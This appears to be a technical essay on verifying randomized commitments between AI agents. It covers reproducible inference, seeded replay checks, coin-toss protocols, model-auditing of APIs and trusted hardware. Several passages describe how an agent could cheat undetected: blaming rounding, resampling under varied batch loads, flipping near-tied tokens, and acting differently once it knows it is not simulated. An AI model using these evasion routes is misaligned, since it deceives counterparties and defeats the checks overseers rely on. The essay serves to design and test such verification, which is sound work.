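An agent that threatens to retaliate with probability 10% claims both that its policy gives a 10% chance of retaliation and that each decision follows an honest draw from that policy. Either claim can be false while the other is true. The agent may follow every draw faithfully when its real probability is 2%, or it may have a true 10% policy but secretly draw again whenever it dislikes the result.

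Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, distinguish bitwise determinism, where the same input always gives exactly the same output, from distributional reproducibility, where outputs vary but their frequencies stay the same. Stable frequencies are enough to check a policy, but to check a single draw, the other side has to repeat it and get the same result.

An inspector can check the policy by reading the threshold in the code or the logits behind a one-word answer. If the model reasons before answering, the inspector's only dependable method is to count the outcomes of many runs.

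The same logits, temperature and seed give the same token, but the logits often change slightly from one run to the next, so the other side may not be able to check a draw by rerunning it.

### Why the same model gives different text

Most of the numbers in a neural network are floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the computer drops the end of 1,253.4. What it drops depends on the order of the additions. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

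The order of additions changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses how to split up the additions partly by the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's logits depend on how many other people are using the model. The article shows that the common explanation, that parallel threads in a graphics processor (GPU) may finish in a different order each time, is mostly wrong, since a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices repeatedly gets exactly the same result.

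To measure the effect, the company asked Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". All 1,000 answers were identical when the company repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which are small GPU programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size.

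Rounding changes a token only when two candidates are nearly tied. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) ran five open-weight models at temperature zero and found that 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens differed between batched requests and a deterministic reference. One changed token is often enough to make the rest of the text diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests alone and then on a busy server. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference and for almost none directly after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially serious in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

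### Why rounding makes a poor coin

Engineers call these differences inference nondeterminism. They look random from outside, so it might seem that an agent could use them to make a random draw without a separate source of randomness, even at temperature zero.

Nobody knows that coin's probability in advance. In the Feynman test, "New York City" had a frequency of 0.8%, but that figure applies only to that prompt on that server under that load. For most tokens, the chance of a change is practically zero. Suppose an agent's logit for SIMULATE is 2.94 higher than its logit for COOPERATE, as a 5% grounding branch requires at temperature 1. In Chu and colleagues' measurements of Llama 3.1 8B, no leading logit moved by more than 0.91. Even if both logits moved that far toward each other, the gap would shrink by only 1.82, and at temperature zero the agent would still always write SIMULATE.

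Whoever runs the server also influences the result. A's owner could process the same request alone, then alongside seven others, then alongside 15, and keep the answer it prefers. This is like trying several seeds, but it leaves no seed for anyone to inspect.

The variation also lets A cheat and then blame rounding if B repeats the draw and gets a different answer. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that settles disputes by running the model again and comparing outputs bit for bit. It calls such variation "catastrophic" for this purpose, although ordinary users would never notice it.

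### What repeatable inference costs

The first batch-invariant kernels were slow. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a standard server produced 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds. The deterministic version took 55 seconds, or 42 after an improvement to one component. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, built on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% for their version. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes draws above temperature zero repeatable too.

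Gond and colleagues point out that this method slows down every request in the batch. When one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, SGLang had to process all of them with the slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56%. Their alternative, LLM-42, first generates tokens in the usual fast way. It then recomputes them in groups of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order, and discards everything after the first token that differs. In the same test, LLM-42's speed was within 3% of normal. This suits a commitment well, since an agent may need a repeatable answer only for the request that contains the draw.

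Other work from 2026 reduces the overhead further. Chu and colleagues recheck a token only when the top two candidates are close. With Llama 3.1 8B, they rechecked about 19% of tokens, which added 29% to the running time, compared with 65% for rechecking every token. They tested the method only at temperature zero, so it doesn't yet cover a sampled draw. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) keep the standard kernels and instead fill each batch to a fixed size.

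In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed that many fast kernels already give repeatable results, and that results vary mostly because the software switches between kernels as the load changes. Detent holds constant the few values that control this choice. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server, while the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another popular serving program, take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

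Xin and colleagues also tested sampled text, which randomized commitments need. On each of three models with up to 70 billion parameters, they generated 512 replies at temperature 1 with known seeds, then regenerated them under a different load. Every reply matched bit for bit, though throughput was 8% to 16% lower than normal. By contrast, seeded replies in SGLang's deterministic mode changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used different sampling settings.

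A server's "deterministic mode" therefore needs testing before two firms rely on it. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the modes of vLLM and SGLang under several kinds of variation. Most configurations passed every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but all of them produced some mismatched logits with Google's Gemma 3 4B. One test compared the logits from writing text one token at a time, as an agent does, with those from feeding the finished text to the model all at once, which saves a checker time. One SGLang configuration gave identical logits in only 3 of 384 such comparisons with Llama. These mismatches may be too small to change any token, but they mean a checker can't simply test whether the logits are exactly equal. The researchers' own server, which they proved repeatable with formal verification software, passed all 5,488 comparisons.

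Two firms checking each other also need matching equipment. Xin and colleagues' outputs match only when the model, type of GPU, software and settings are the same. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a checker with the same hardware can repeat a result exactly, even from a server running at full speed, if the operator records the hardware, the weights, the software versions, how the model was split across the GPUs and the size of every batch. This holds on Nvidia hardware as long as the software avoids one type of operation whose order isn't fixed.

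Using whole numbers would avoid the problem, because they add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical outputs from a small language model on an Apple laptop chip and an AMD server processor, which have different designs.

Joshi and colleagues oppose making inference deterministic. They argue that one fixed answer per prompt hides a model's uncertainty and its rare dangerous responses, and that developers should aim for stable frequencies instead. This is a reasonable criticism of evaluating models only at temperature zero, but it is weaker against repeating a seeded draw, because different seeds still give different answers.

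### Replaying a draw with a shared seed

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a check called Token-DiFR that tolerates small numerical differences. It relies on a sampling method that most modern serving software uses, known as Gumbel-max. The software draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. It multiplies each number by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total:

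chosen token = the *i* with the largest *z*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ,

where *z*ᵢ is the logit, *T* the temperature and *g*ᵢ the random number. This gives every token exactly the probability that the softmax formula assigns it. The seed fixes all the random numbers, so the only thing that can differ between two honest computers is the logits.

The checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model, adds the same random numbers to the model's values for the possible tokens, and finds the token with the highest total at each position. The score for the agent's token is that highest total minus the total for the agent's token. The score is zero if the two tokens are the same, small if their totals were nearly tied, and large if the agent's token had a much lower total.

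Suppose that A's logits are 0 for COOPERATE and 2.94 for SIMULATE, and that the seed gives random numbers of 4.10 and 0.30. Adding these to the logits gives totals of 4.10 and 3.24, so A should cooperate outright. If A writes SIMULATE instead, its score is the difference, 0.86, and B has good reason to be suspicious. If the first random number had been 3.28, COOPERATE would have won by only 0.04, and A's computer might honestly have picked SIMULATE.

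Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open-weight models with different GPUs and software. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They then changed the server in ways that a dishonest or careless operator might. The method could distinguish a model with heavily compressed weights from the real one almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a wrong seed took 100 to 500 tokens, and detecting more subtle changes usually took between 1,000 and 5,000. One of the smallest changes, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, remained hard to detect on one model when the two sides had different GPUs.

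A slightly altered model usually writes the same token as the original, often more than 95% of the time, so a single token typically isn't enough to detect the change reliably. The researchers therefore average the scores over a long text.

Simpler checks can't establish that a draw was honest. A checker who doesn't know the seed could measure how probable the agent's tokens were on average, but the researchers defeated this check by adjusting the temperature of an altered model. They also tested compressed records of the model's internal activity, which reveal within a few tokens whether the model's weights have been compressed. These records show that the right model processed the text, but not that an honest draw produced it. A could write "spare" itself, run the model on that text, and pass the check.

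### A commitment decided by one token

A grounding branch or a threat may depend on a single word, which makes the check harder because B can't average over many words. It also makes the check easier in one way, because B only needs to know whether that word should have been a different one, not whether A's server is slightly misconfigured, and a swapped word usually has a high score.

Karvonen and colleagues did not test commitments, but the following calculation illustrates how much room rounding leaves. Let *p* be the probability of COOPERATE at temperature 1, and let *z* be its logit minus the logit of SIMULATE, so *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Let *n* be the random number for COOPERATE minus the one for SIMULATE. The agent cooperates outright if *z* + *n* is above zero.

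Suppose that the two sides' values of *z* can differ by at most η (eta) through rounding alone. If B finds that *z* + *n* lies between −η and η, the draw is too close to call, because A could honestly have got either answer. That range has a width of 2η, so for small η its probability is about 2η times the probability density of *n* at the point −*z*. The difference between two Gumbel numbers follows the logistic distribution, whose density at any point is *F* × (1 − *F*), where *F* is the probability of a lower value. At −*z*, *F* equals 1 − *p*. The share of draws that are too close to call is therefore about

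2η*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.05 and η = 0.1, this is 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0095, or about 1% of draws.

A dishonest agent could decide all of these draws in its own favour without failing the check. The next table shows how far it could lower the true probability by doing so. The table uses the exact formula because the approximation becomes less accurate as η grows.

| η | 5% branch: too close to call | 5% branch: lowest true probability | 10% threat: too close to call | 10% threat: lowest true probability |
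|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| 0.33 | 3.2% | 3.6% | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| 0.91 | 9.5% | 2.1% | 17.4% | 4.3% |

None of this matters much for the grounding branch, because the chains end even at 2.1%, although they average about 48 runs instead of 20. A's threat is more fragile. In its precise version, the chance of suspension has to exceed 7.7% to deter B, so the threat fails once η is above about 0.29.

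A tolerance of 0.1 may be too small. Chu and colleagues measured the largest change among the top 50 logits when a request was part of a batch. The median of this change ranged from 0.25 to 1.66 across their five models, and was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between two logits may change by less than this, or by up to twice as much if they move in opposite directions. Two firms would have to measure η for their own model and equipment, or use repeatable inference on matching equipment to reduce it to zero.

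Within these limits, the check works well against a crude cheat. If A always wrote "spare", whatever the draw, B would catch it in 91% of the cases where the draw called for suspension with η at 0.1, and in 74% with η at 0.33. But B has to check every draw. Karvonen and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of outputs to save money. Sampling works against a fault that affects all outputs, but it gives little protection against an agent that cheats once, on the draw that matters.

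An agent that reasons before it answers has far more opportunities to cheat. Suppose that A writes 500 tokens of reasoning and that, for 1% of them, the check would accept either of two tokens. A then has about five places where it could choose the other token, and each choice would lead to different reasoning from that point on. If the honest reasoning ended in suspension, the new reasoning would end in mercy about nine times out of ten, so A would probably need to change only one token.

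All of this requires B to have A's weights, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. If ordinary code makes the draw, as recommended earlier, B does not need to replay it. B then needs to know only the random number, the threshold and what A did. Suppose the threshold is 0.05. If the number is 0.02, A should have cooperated. If it is 0.62, A should have simulated B and copied the result, and checking this still requires a repeatable run of B's agent.

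### Who chooses the seed

A replay shows that an action follows from a seed, but it can't show that the seed was fair. If A chooses the seed, it can try several and keep the one it likes. If B chooses the seed and can predict the result, it will pick one that spares B.

In 1981, the computer scientist Manuel Blum showed how two people who don't trust each other can toss a coin by telephone. Each contributes to the result, and the first commits to a choice before hearing the second's. A modern version uses a hash, the short file fingerprint described earlier. Suppose B has withheld a forecast, and A must suspend B if a number drawn from 1 to 100 is 10 or less.

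1. A secretly picks 47 and a long random string. It sends B the hash of the two together. B can't work out the 47 from the hash, and A can't later find another number that fits it. Without the random string, B could hash all 100 possible numbers and see which one matched.
2. B picks 58 and sends it openly.
3. A reveals the 47 and the string. B hashes them and confirms that the result is what A sent in the first step.
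4. Both add the numbers and subtract 100 if the total is above 100. Here 47 + 58 = 105, which becomes 5. A has to suspend B.

One party picking at random is enough to make every result equally likely, as in Cooper and colleagues' XOR method, which suits longer seeds. Their method also requires that neither owner sees the other's string before choosing, and the hash ensures this.

The weak point comes after the second step, when A knows that the result is 5 but B doesn't. A suspension is as bad for A as for B, so A may claim that its connection failed and ask for a new toss. One repeat cuts the chance of suspension from 10% to 1%, and unlimited repeats cut it to zero. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no two-party protocol can completely remove this advantage if the honest party must always end up with a result, though extra rounds of messages can make it smaller.

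A contract can instead make quitting unattractive. It can state that if either party fails to send its message within an hour, the result counts as "suspend". Both firms lose from a suspension, so neither gains by quitting. When the toss decides whether A takes its grounding branch and cooperates outright, the two sides have different interests, so the default has to depend on who quits. A's silence could count as a draw that makes A cooperate outright, and B's silence as a draw that doesn't. These rules also penalise a firm whose connection really failed, and they require a reliable record of who went silent, so the parties would have to rely on the host again.

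A public randomness beacon avoids the problem because neither side can stop it. It publishes new random numbers at fixed times for anyone to use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run one that publishes 512 random bits every minute. In another, called drand, several independent organisations compute each value together, so that a few dishonest members can't predict or choose it. Under A's rule, the draw could use the first value that drand publishes after 17:00 UTC on Friday. Hashing this value together with the contract's name and the week number would give each contract its own draw.

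With either a beacon or a joint toss, the draw has to come after the breach. If B knew the number before deciding whether to send its forecast, it could withhold the forecast only in the weeks when the number would spare it. A's policy also has to be final before the draw. If A's model does the sampling and A knows the seed, A can reword the prompt until it gets the answer it wants. A could prevent this suspicion by publishing a hash of its prompt and settings before the draw.

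A beacon requires both sides to trust its operators, who might see a number early or influence it. This risk is small for two firms exchanging forecasts, since the operators have no stake in the outcome. It would be greater if many valuable contracts depended on the same number.

### Proving a draw without revealing the agent

Sometimes an agent can't publish its random number in advance. If it guards one of four servers at random, for example, publishing the number would tell the attacker which server to avoid. The agent could instead publish a hash of its seed at the start of the month and reveal the seed at the end, so that the other side can check all the month's draws. But if the model itself does the sampling, the other side would also need the weights and the prompt, which the owner may never want to reveal.

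A zero-knowledge proof could solve this. It shows cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing anything beyond the result. A's owner could publish a fingerprint of the model's weights and prompt, and later prove to B that this model and prompt, with the agreed seed, produced "spare", without revealing the weights or the prompt.

The main obstacle is the time a proof takes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (one run through the network) of a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 986 seconds to create the fingerprints. At 803 seconds per pass, proving a text of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. A 2025 system took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

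These figures rule out proofs of long reasoning, but a commitment that depends on one token may still be practical because it needs a proof of only one forward pass. Two firms might accept a wait of 13 or 44 minutes before a 13-week suspension. A chain of 20 simulations would take 4 to 15 hours, even if every agent answered in one token without reasoning.

Proofs for larger models still take a long time to produce. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a proof for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Preparing the model took about 5.4 hours, and each inference then took about 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent running the model in integer arithmetic to produce a record for the proof. Checking the proof took only 46 seconds on an ordinary processor, without the model's weights. The method proves only a sample of the model's layers, so cheating in a single layer could go undetected. A proof that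 B can check without the weights may still reveal something about them, so it isn't necessarily zero-knowledge.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the work by requiring proofs only for audited queries. The server commits to its logits each time it makes a choice. For an audited query, it proves that its choices follow from those logits and shows how far the logits are from those of the claimed model. This stops A from blaming rounding for a choice that contradicts its own logits. A could adjust the logits slightly before committing, so the tolerance calculated above still applies.

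The proof is much smaller if the draw happens outside the model. The owner would only have to prove that a secret number, fixed in advance by its hash, is above or below a threshold. That involves far less computation than a forward pass with billions of weights.

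## Can one agent obtain the means to run the other?

Even if B can check A's random number without access to A's model, an agent with ε = 0.05 still has to run the other agent 19 times out of 20. It therefore needs either a working copy of the other agent or a service that runs one on request.

### Weights are only part of the agent

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If B's agent uses such a model, A can run it but can't tell whether B will share its forecast, because the same model may share it under one prompt and withhold it under another. Prompts can also change without the owner's approval. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents that year in which users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each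 conversation. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

A's copy of B would also need B's memory, tools and surrounding code. The specification for Karvonen and colleagues' replay check covers the weights, numerical precision, decoding settings and seed. That is enough to check a model's output for a given input, but an agent's memory, tools and code determine the input.

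B's owner has good reasons to hide these parts. The prompt may state the highest price the firm will pay, and the memory may record talks with other suppliers. Anyone who could run the agent privately thousands of times could search for a message that makes it share while A withholds. If B uses a closed model, its owner doesn't even have the weights, which belong to the company that sells access to the model.

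A secret prompt can also leak through the agent's behaviour. Suppose B's prompt sets a maximum price, a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100. If A is the seller and can run B's agent on any offer, it can find the maximum in at most seven runs by starting at $50 and halving the range after each answer. Whoever runs the simulation could prevent this by showing A only how B's agent treats A's real agent, but that would also rule out tests against a dummy opponent, which are the easiest way to measure a grounding branch.

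### Four ways to give access

A could run B's agent in four ways, which differ in who controls the run and what each side learns.

| Arrangement | Seed | Prompt | Decoding settings | What A can verify | What B exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A runs open weights itself | A chooses it | B hands it over | A applies B's settings | How that model behaves with that prompt | Prompt, memory, tools and code |
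| A calls an API to B's agent | B or its provider | B keeps it secret | B chooses them | How often the agent gives each answer | Its answers to anything A asks |
| One provider serves both agents | The provider | B registers it | The provider applies B's settings | Only what the provider vouches for | Answers to A, and any parts the provider didn't already hold |
| A neutral host runs both on trusted hardware | Code inside the hardware | B supplies it encrypted | Code inside the hardware | That a known program ran | The agreed outputs, if the hardware is secure |

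Open weights give A the most control. A can supply the random numbers itself, as Cooper and colleagues' construction requires, and doesn't have to trust a third party to run the model. But A needs suitable hardware. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) note in *Model Equality Testing* that most users can run Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, only through someone else's API (a service that accepts requests over the internet and returns the model's replies).

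If B gives A access to its agent through an API, A sees only the answers and B keeps everything else secret. If B shares its prompt, A can instead send that prompt to the public API for the same model. A then controls the prompt and some of the settings, but it has to trust the provider to run the model it claims to serve.

A provider that serves both agents already has the weights and sees both prompts. It could offer a call that runs B's registered agent and returns only "share" or "withhold", so B would reveal little to A. But B's memory and tools may be on B's own computers, where the provider can't run them. Both sides would also have to trust the provider to use the right model and draw the random numbers honestly.

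### What public APIs return

Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to its top few tokens. If B's agent answers in one word without reasoning first, A could see a 5% grounding branch directly from a single call. Log probabilities describe the model at temperature 1, so A would also need to know the temperature B uses.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 providers in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20 log probabilities, five others returned between one and five, and four, including Anthropic, returned none. Seven gave users full control of the usual decoding settings, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek gave partial control. OpenRouter is a gateway to more than 500 models, and each endpoint on it is one provider's service for one model. Chauvin and colleagues found that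 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

Access to closed models was still patchy in July 2026. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained usable log probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both old by then, but not from the other closed endpoints it tested. Providers have a reason to withhold log probabilities, because researchers have used them to recover hidden prompts and details of a model's architecture.

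A seed setting doesn't make an API's output repeatable, because the logits can still vary. OpenAI introduced one in 2023 but promised only to do its best to make output repeatable. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, and the model's log probabilities fluctuated throughout. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers' versions of two open models at temperature zero, where the seed plays no role. No reply exactly matched the one from their own copy of the model.

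### Testing which model an API serves

A provider may save money by serving a smaller or compressed model under the original's name, or it may make mistakes in running the model. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2. At some of them, the model's tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of the reference version.

Gao and colleagues devised a statistical check called Model Equality Testing. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the replies position by position. If replies from different sources match in fewer positions than replies from the same source, the API is probably serving something other than that model.

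With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across different types of compression and watermarking, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, and the test flagged 11 of them. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints' replies differed from the original model's as much as those of a different model did.

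A provider that swaps models only occasionally is much harder to catch. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from an original model and a compressed version of it. When one reply in five came from the compressed version, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider. A commitment may affect even fewer replies, at most one in ten for a 5% grounding branch or a 10% threat. But the test would more easily detect an occasional switch to a clearly different model, because a compressed model's replies are very similar to the original's.

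A dishonest provider could also recognise the auditor's prompts and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) counters this by drawing prompts from ordinary conversations and sending each to the API only once. The trusted copy answers each prompt 100 times. The auditor scores every reply by how highly the trusted copy ranks its tokens, then finds where the API's reply falls among the 100. If the models are the same, these positions should be evenly spread across many prompts.

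Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts per test and varied the share of replies that came from the altered model from none to all. Averaged over these shares, the test detected heavily compressed 4-bit versions of three models 39% to 64% of the time. It detected less compressed 8-bit versions of two of the models about 5% of the time, which is no better than chance. The researchers haven't tried the test against an opponent who knows the method.

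### What the tests miss about the prompt

When a hidden prompt told the model to ignore its safety rules, the rank-based test caught it 86% to 90% of the time on the same average. But Zhu and colleagues knew how the model should behave without the hidden prompt. To test B's agent this way, A would need a trusted copy with B's real prompt, which B wants to keep secret. Without that copy, the test would flag any prompt that noticeably changed the replies, even if B had described its agent honestly.

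Tests can miss an instruction that rarely affects an agent's replies. If B's prompt includes the line "Withhold the forecast in the last week of the contract," A could run hundreds of tests without noticing it, because the line would hardly change the agent's replies to most inputs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, cautions that Model Equality Testing covers only the samples it evaluates and doesn't certify that a provider serves the model faithfully.

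A can at least find out whether B's agent has changed since the last test, even without access to the agent's weights or prompt. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" repeatedly, request one token each time, and compare the average log probabilities with earlier ones. This can detect a change as small as a single step of further training. At the prices they used, hourly checks of one endpoint cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output tokens. The method finds prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely, because even a small change to the model can then alter how often each appears.

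These methods can't distinguish a revised policy from a harmless software update. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and detected about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.9 at Nebius. After each such change, A would have to test B's agent again.

### Running both agents on trusted hardware

A neutral host could run both agents without either owner seeing the other's prompt. The owners can hide the prompts from the host too by using a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor keeps encrypted and isolated from the rest of the machine. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs extend this protection to language models under the name confidential computing.

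One interaction could work as follows:

1. The owners agree on the program that will run their agents, and each reads its code. The program draws the random numbers, runs the chain of simulations, and releases only the final actions.
2. The host starts the program. Each owner sends the hardware a fresh random number and receives a signed report, called an attestation. The report contains that number, which shows that it isn't an old one, and a fingerprint of the software that started. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes this exchange for Nvidia's GPUs, with a similar signed report from the main processor.
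3. If the fingerprint matches the agreed program, each owner sends its agent in encrypted form, with a key that only the protected program can use.
4. The program runs both agents and sends each owner the result.

The attestation can also include a fingerprint of B's prompt, which would let A confirm that two runs used the same prompt without seeing the prompt itself. If B uses a closed model, its provider would have to supply the weights to the protected program. Cai and colleagues think the main obstacle to this approach is getting providers to take part.

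Speed is less of an obstacle. When Cai and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100, the protection reduced output by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with careful configuration, but 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so an independent measurement would be useful.

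Large models also need the newer chips for their encryption. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts data moving between the GPU and the main processor, but not data in the GPU's own memory or on the direct links between GPUs. The next generation also encrypts the memory and the links.

This arrangement still requires trust in several companies. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) lists Intel's and Nvidia's hardware and Intel's service for checking reports among the components that must be trusted. The system doesn't require trust in the machine's owner or operating system, but recent attacks have weakened that claim.

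*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the keys that sign attestations. The attacker could then pass Nvidia's check while running a model with no protection. Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against these attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chip designers gave up this protection for speed, so it matters who operates the servers.

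Other attacks don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestations on AMD processors. AMD has listed firmware updates for it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attestation shows which software is running but not which machine the user is connected to, so an attacker could redirect the connection to a compromised machine.

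B's owner therefore shouldn't host the hardware. An attestation from a machine in B's building is weak evidence, because B could have tampered with the machine. A large cloud company with no stake in the forecasts has much less reason to cheat. It could still switch the machine off, and *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving properties of large models on such hardware, doesn't try to prevent this. The two firms would need a default outcome for interrupted runs, as they did for a party that quits a coin toss.

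### What one interaction costs

At ε = 0.05, each side's chain averages 20 runs. Suppose every run calls the model once to judge the simulated reply. Chauvin and colleagues put GPT-4.1's price in 2025 at $3 per million tokens read and $12 per million written. At these prices, a run that reads 4,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs 2.4 cents, half for reading and half for writing. The table compares this cost with that of an agent that reads long documents and reasons at length.

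| | Short task | Long task |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read and written per run | 4,000 and 1,000 | 100,000 and 10,000 |
| One run | $0.024 | $0.42 |
| One chain of 20 runs | $0.48 | $8.40 |
| Both sides' chains | $0.96 | $16.80 |
| An unusually long chain of 90 runs | $2.16 | $37.80 |

GPT-4.1 is an old model and prices vary widely, but the cost of the chains is proportional to the price per token. With a model five times as expensive per token, the two chains for the short task would cost $4.80. That is a minor expense for a supply contract but too much for agents trading data worth a few cents.

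The runs also take time because each has to wait for the result of the one below it. Cai and colleagues measured roughly 100 tokens a second for a small model handling one request at a time. At 100 tokens a second, writing the replies takes over three minutes for a chain of short tasks and 33 minutes for a chain of long ones.

B could offer to pay for A's simulations. Kovařík and colleagues point out that A would then have an incentive to do less checking than B paid for and keep the difference. A host that runs both agents could prevent this by charging B directly for each completed run.

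### How many runs confirm a probability

A single interaction runs B's agent only once directly, and the other runs are nested inside that one. To confirm a stated probability, A has to run B's agent many times on independent random numbers. If an event has probability *p*, the chance that it never occurs in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% confidence upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*. For example, if B's agent never defects in 300 runs, its probability of defecting in that situation is probably below 1%.

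A can test B's grounding branch against a dummy that always withholds, as described earlier for short programs. Eight runs in which B's agent never shares are enough to conclude that ε is below its ceiling of 1/3. If the agent shares even once, ε isn't zero. If its true rate of sharing is 5%, A has a 95% chance of seeing it share at least once in 60 runs.

A threat is much harder to confirm when its probability is only slightly above the level needed to deter. A's suspension threat deters B only if the true probability of suspension exceeds 7.7%. Suppose A's model decides whether to suspend without a host's draw, and the true probability is 10%. B would need about 1,270 runs for a 90% chance of showing that the probability exceeds 7.7%, with a 5% risk of error. But B can run these tests on a copy of A's model instead of defying A in real dealings.

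| What the tester wants to establish | Runs | Cost at $0.024 per run |
|---|---|---|
| ε is below 1/3, if the branch never appears | 8 | $0.19 |
| ε is above zero, if it is really 5% | 60 | $1.44 |
| Defection is below 1%, if none appears | 300 | $7.20 |
| A 10% threat exceeds 7.7% | 1,270 | $30 |
| A rate near 5%, with a standard error of half a point | 1,900 | $46 |
| Defection is below 0.1%, if none appears | 3,000 | $72 |

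The costs assume that the agent's opponent in each test is a simple script. If the opponent were another agent that ran its own simulations, each test would start a chain of further simulations, and 300 tests would take about 6,000 runs and cost $144.

The calculations also require independent runs, which A can guarantee only if it controls the random numbers or trusts whoever does. An API might return a stored reply to a repeated question. Gao and colleagues note that Fireworks disclosed a form of this called semantic caching, which reuses replies for similar requests. If B's provider did the same, A could make 300 calls and receive the same draw 300 times.

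## Would the agent act in a simulation as it does in the real interaction?

A's commitment depends on how B's agent behaves when real forecasts are at stake. A may run the agent 300 times without seeing it defect, but those runs are informative about the real interaction only if the agent can't tell a simulation from the real interaction, or doesn't act on the difference. Some of the theory assumes this. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), for example, a player who simulates another learns what the other will do in the actual game.

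### How the theory hides the real run

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show why an agent may defect if it can tell that it is not being simulated. Suppose two agents watch a simulation of their copies playing the prisoner's dilemma before playing it themselves, but the copies watch no simulation first. An agent that has watched a simulation then knows it is real. It defects because nothing it does can affect what its opponent has already seen.

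The remedy is to let the simulated copies watch simulations too, with a 1% chance at each level that the device does not run another, so that the nesting ends. An agent that has watched a simulation then has only a 1% chance of being the real one rather than a simulated copy.

The programs of Cooper and colleagues get the same protection from their random lists. A simulated program that receives the real program's list without its first number can work out how many steps came before its own. But the shortened list looks like any other random list, so the program can't determine whether more steps follow. Similarly, a player in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round knows how many rounds it has played but not whether this one is the last.

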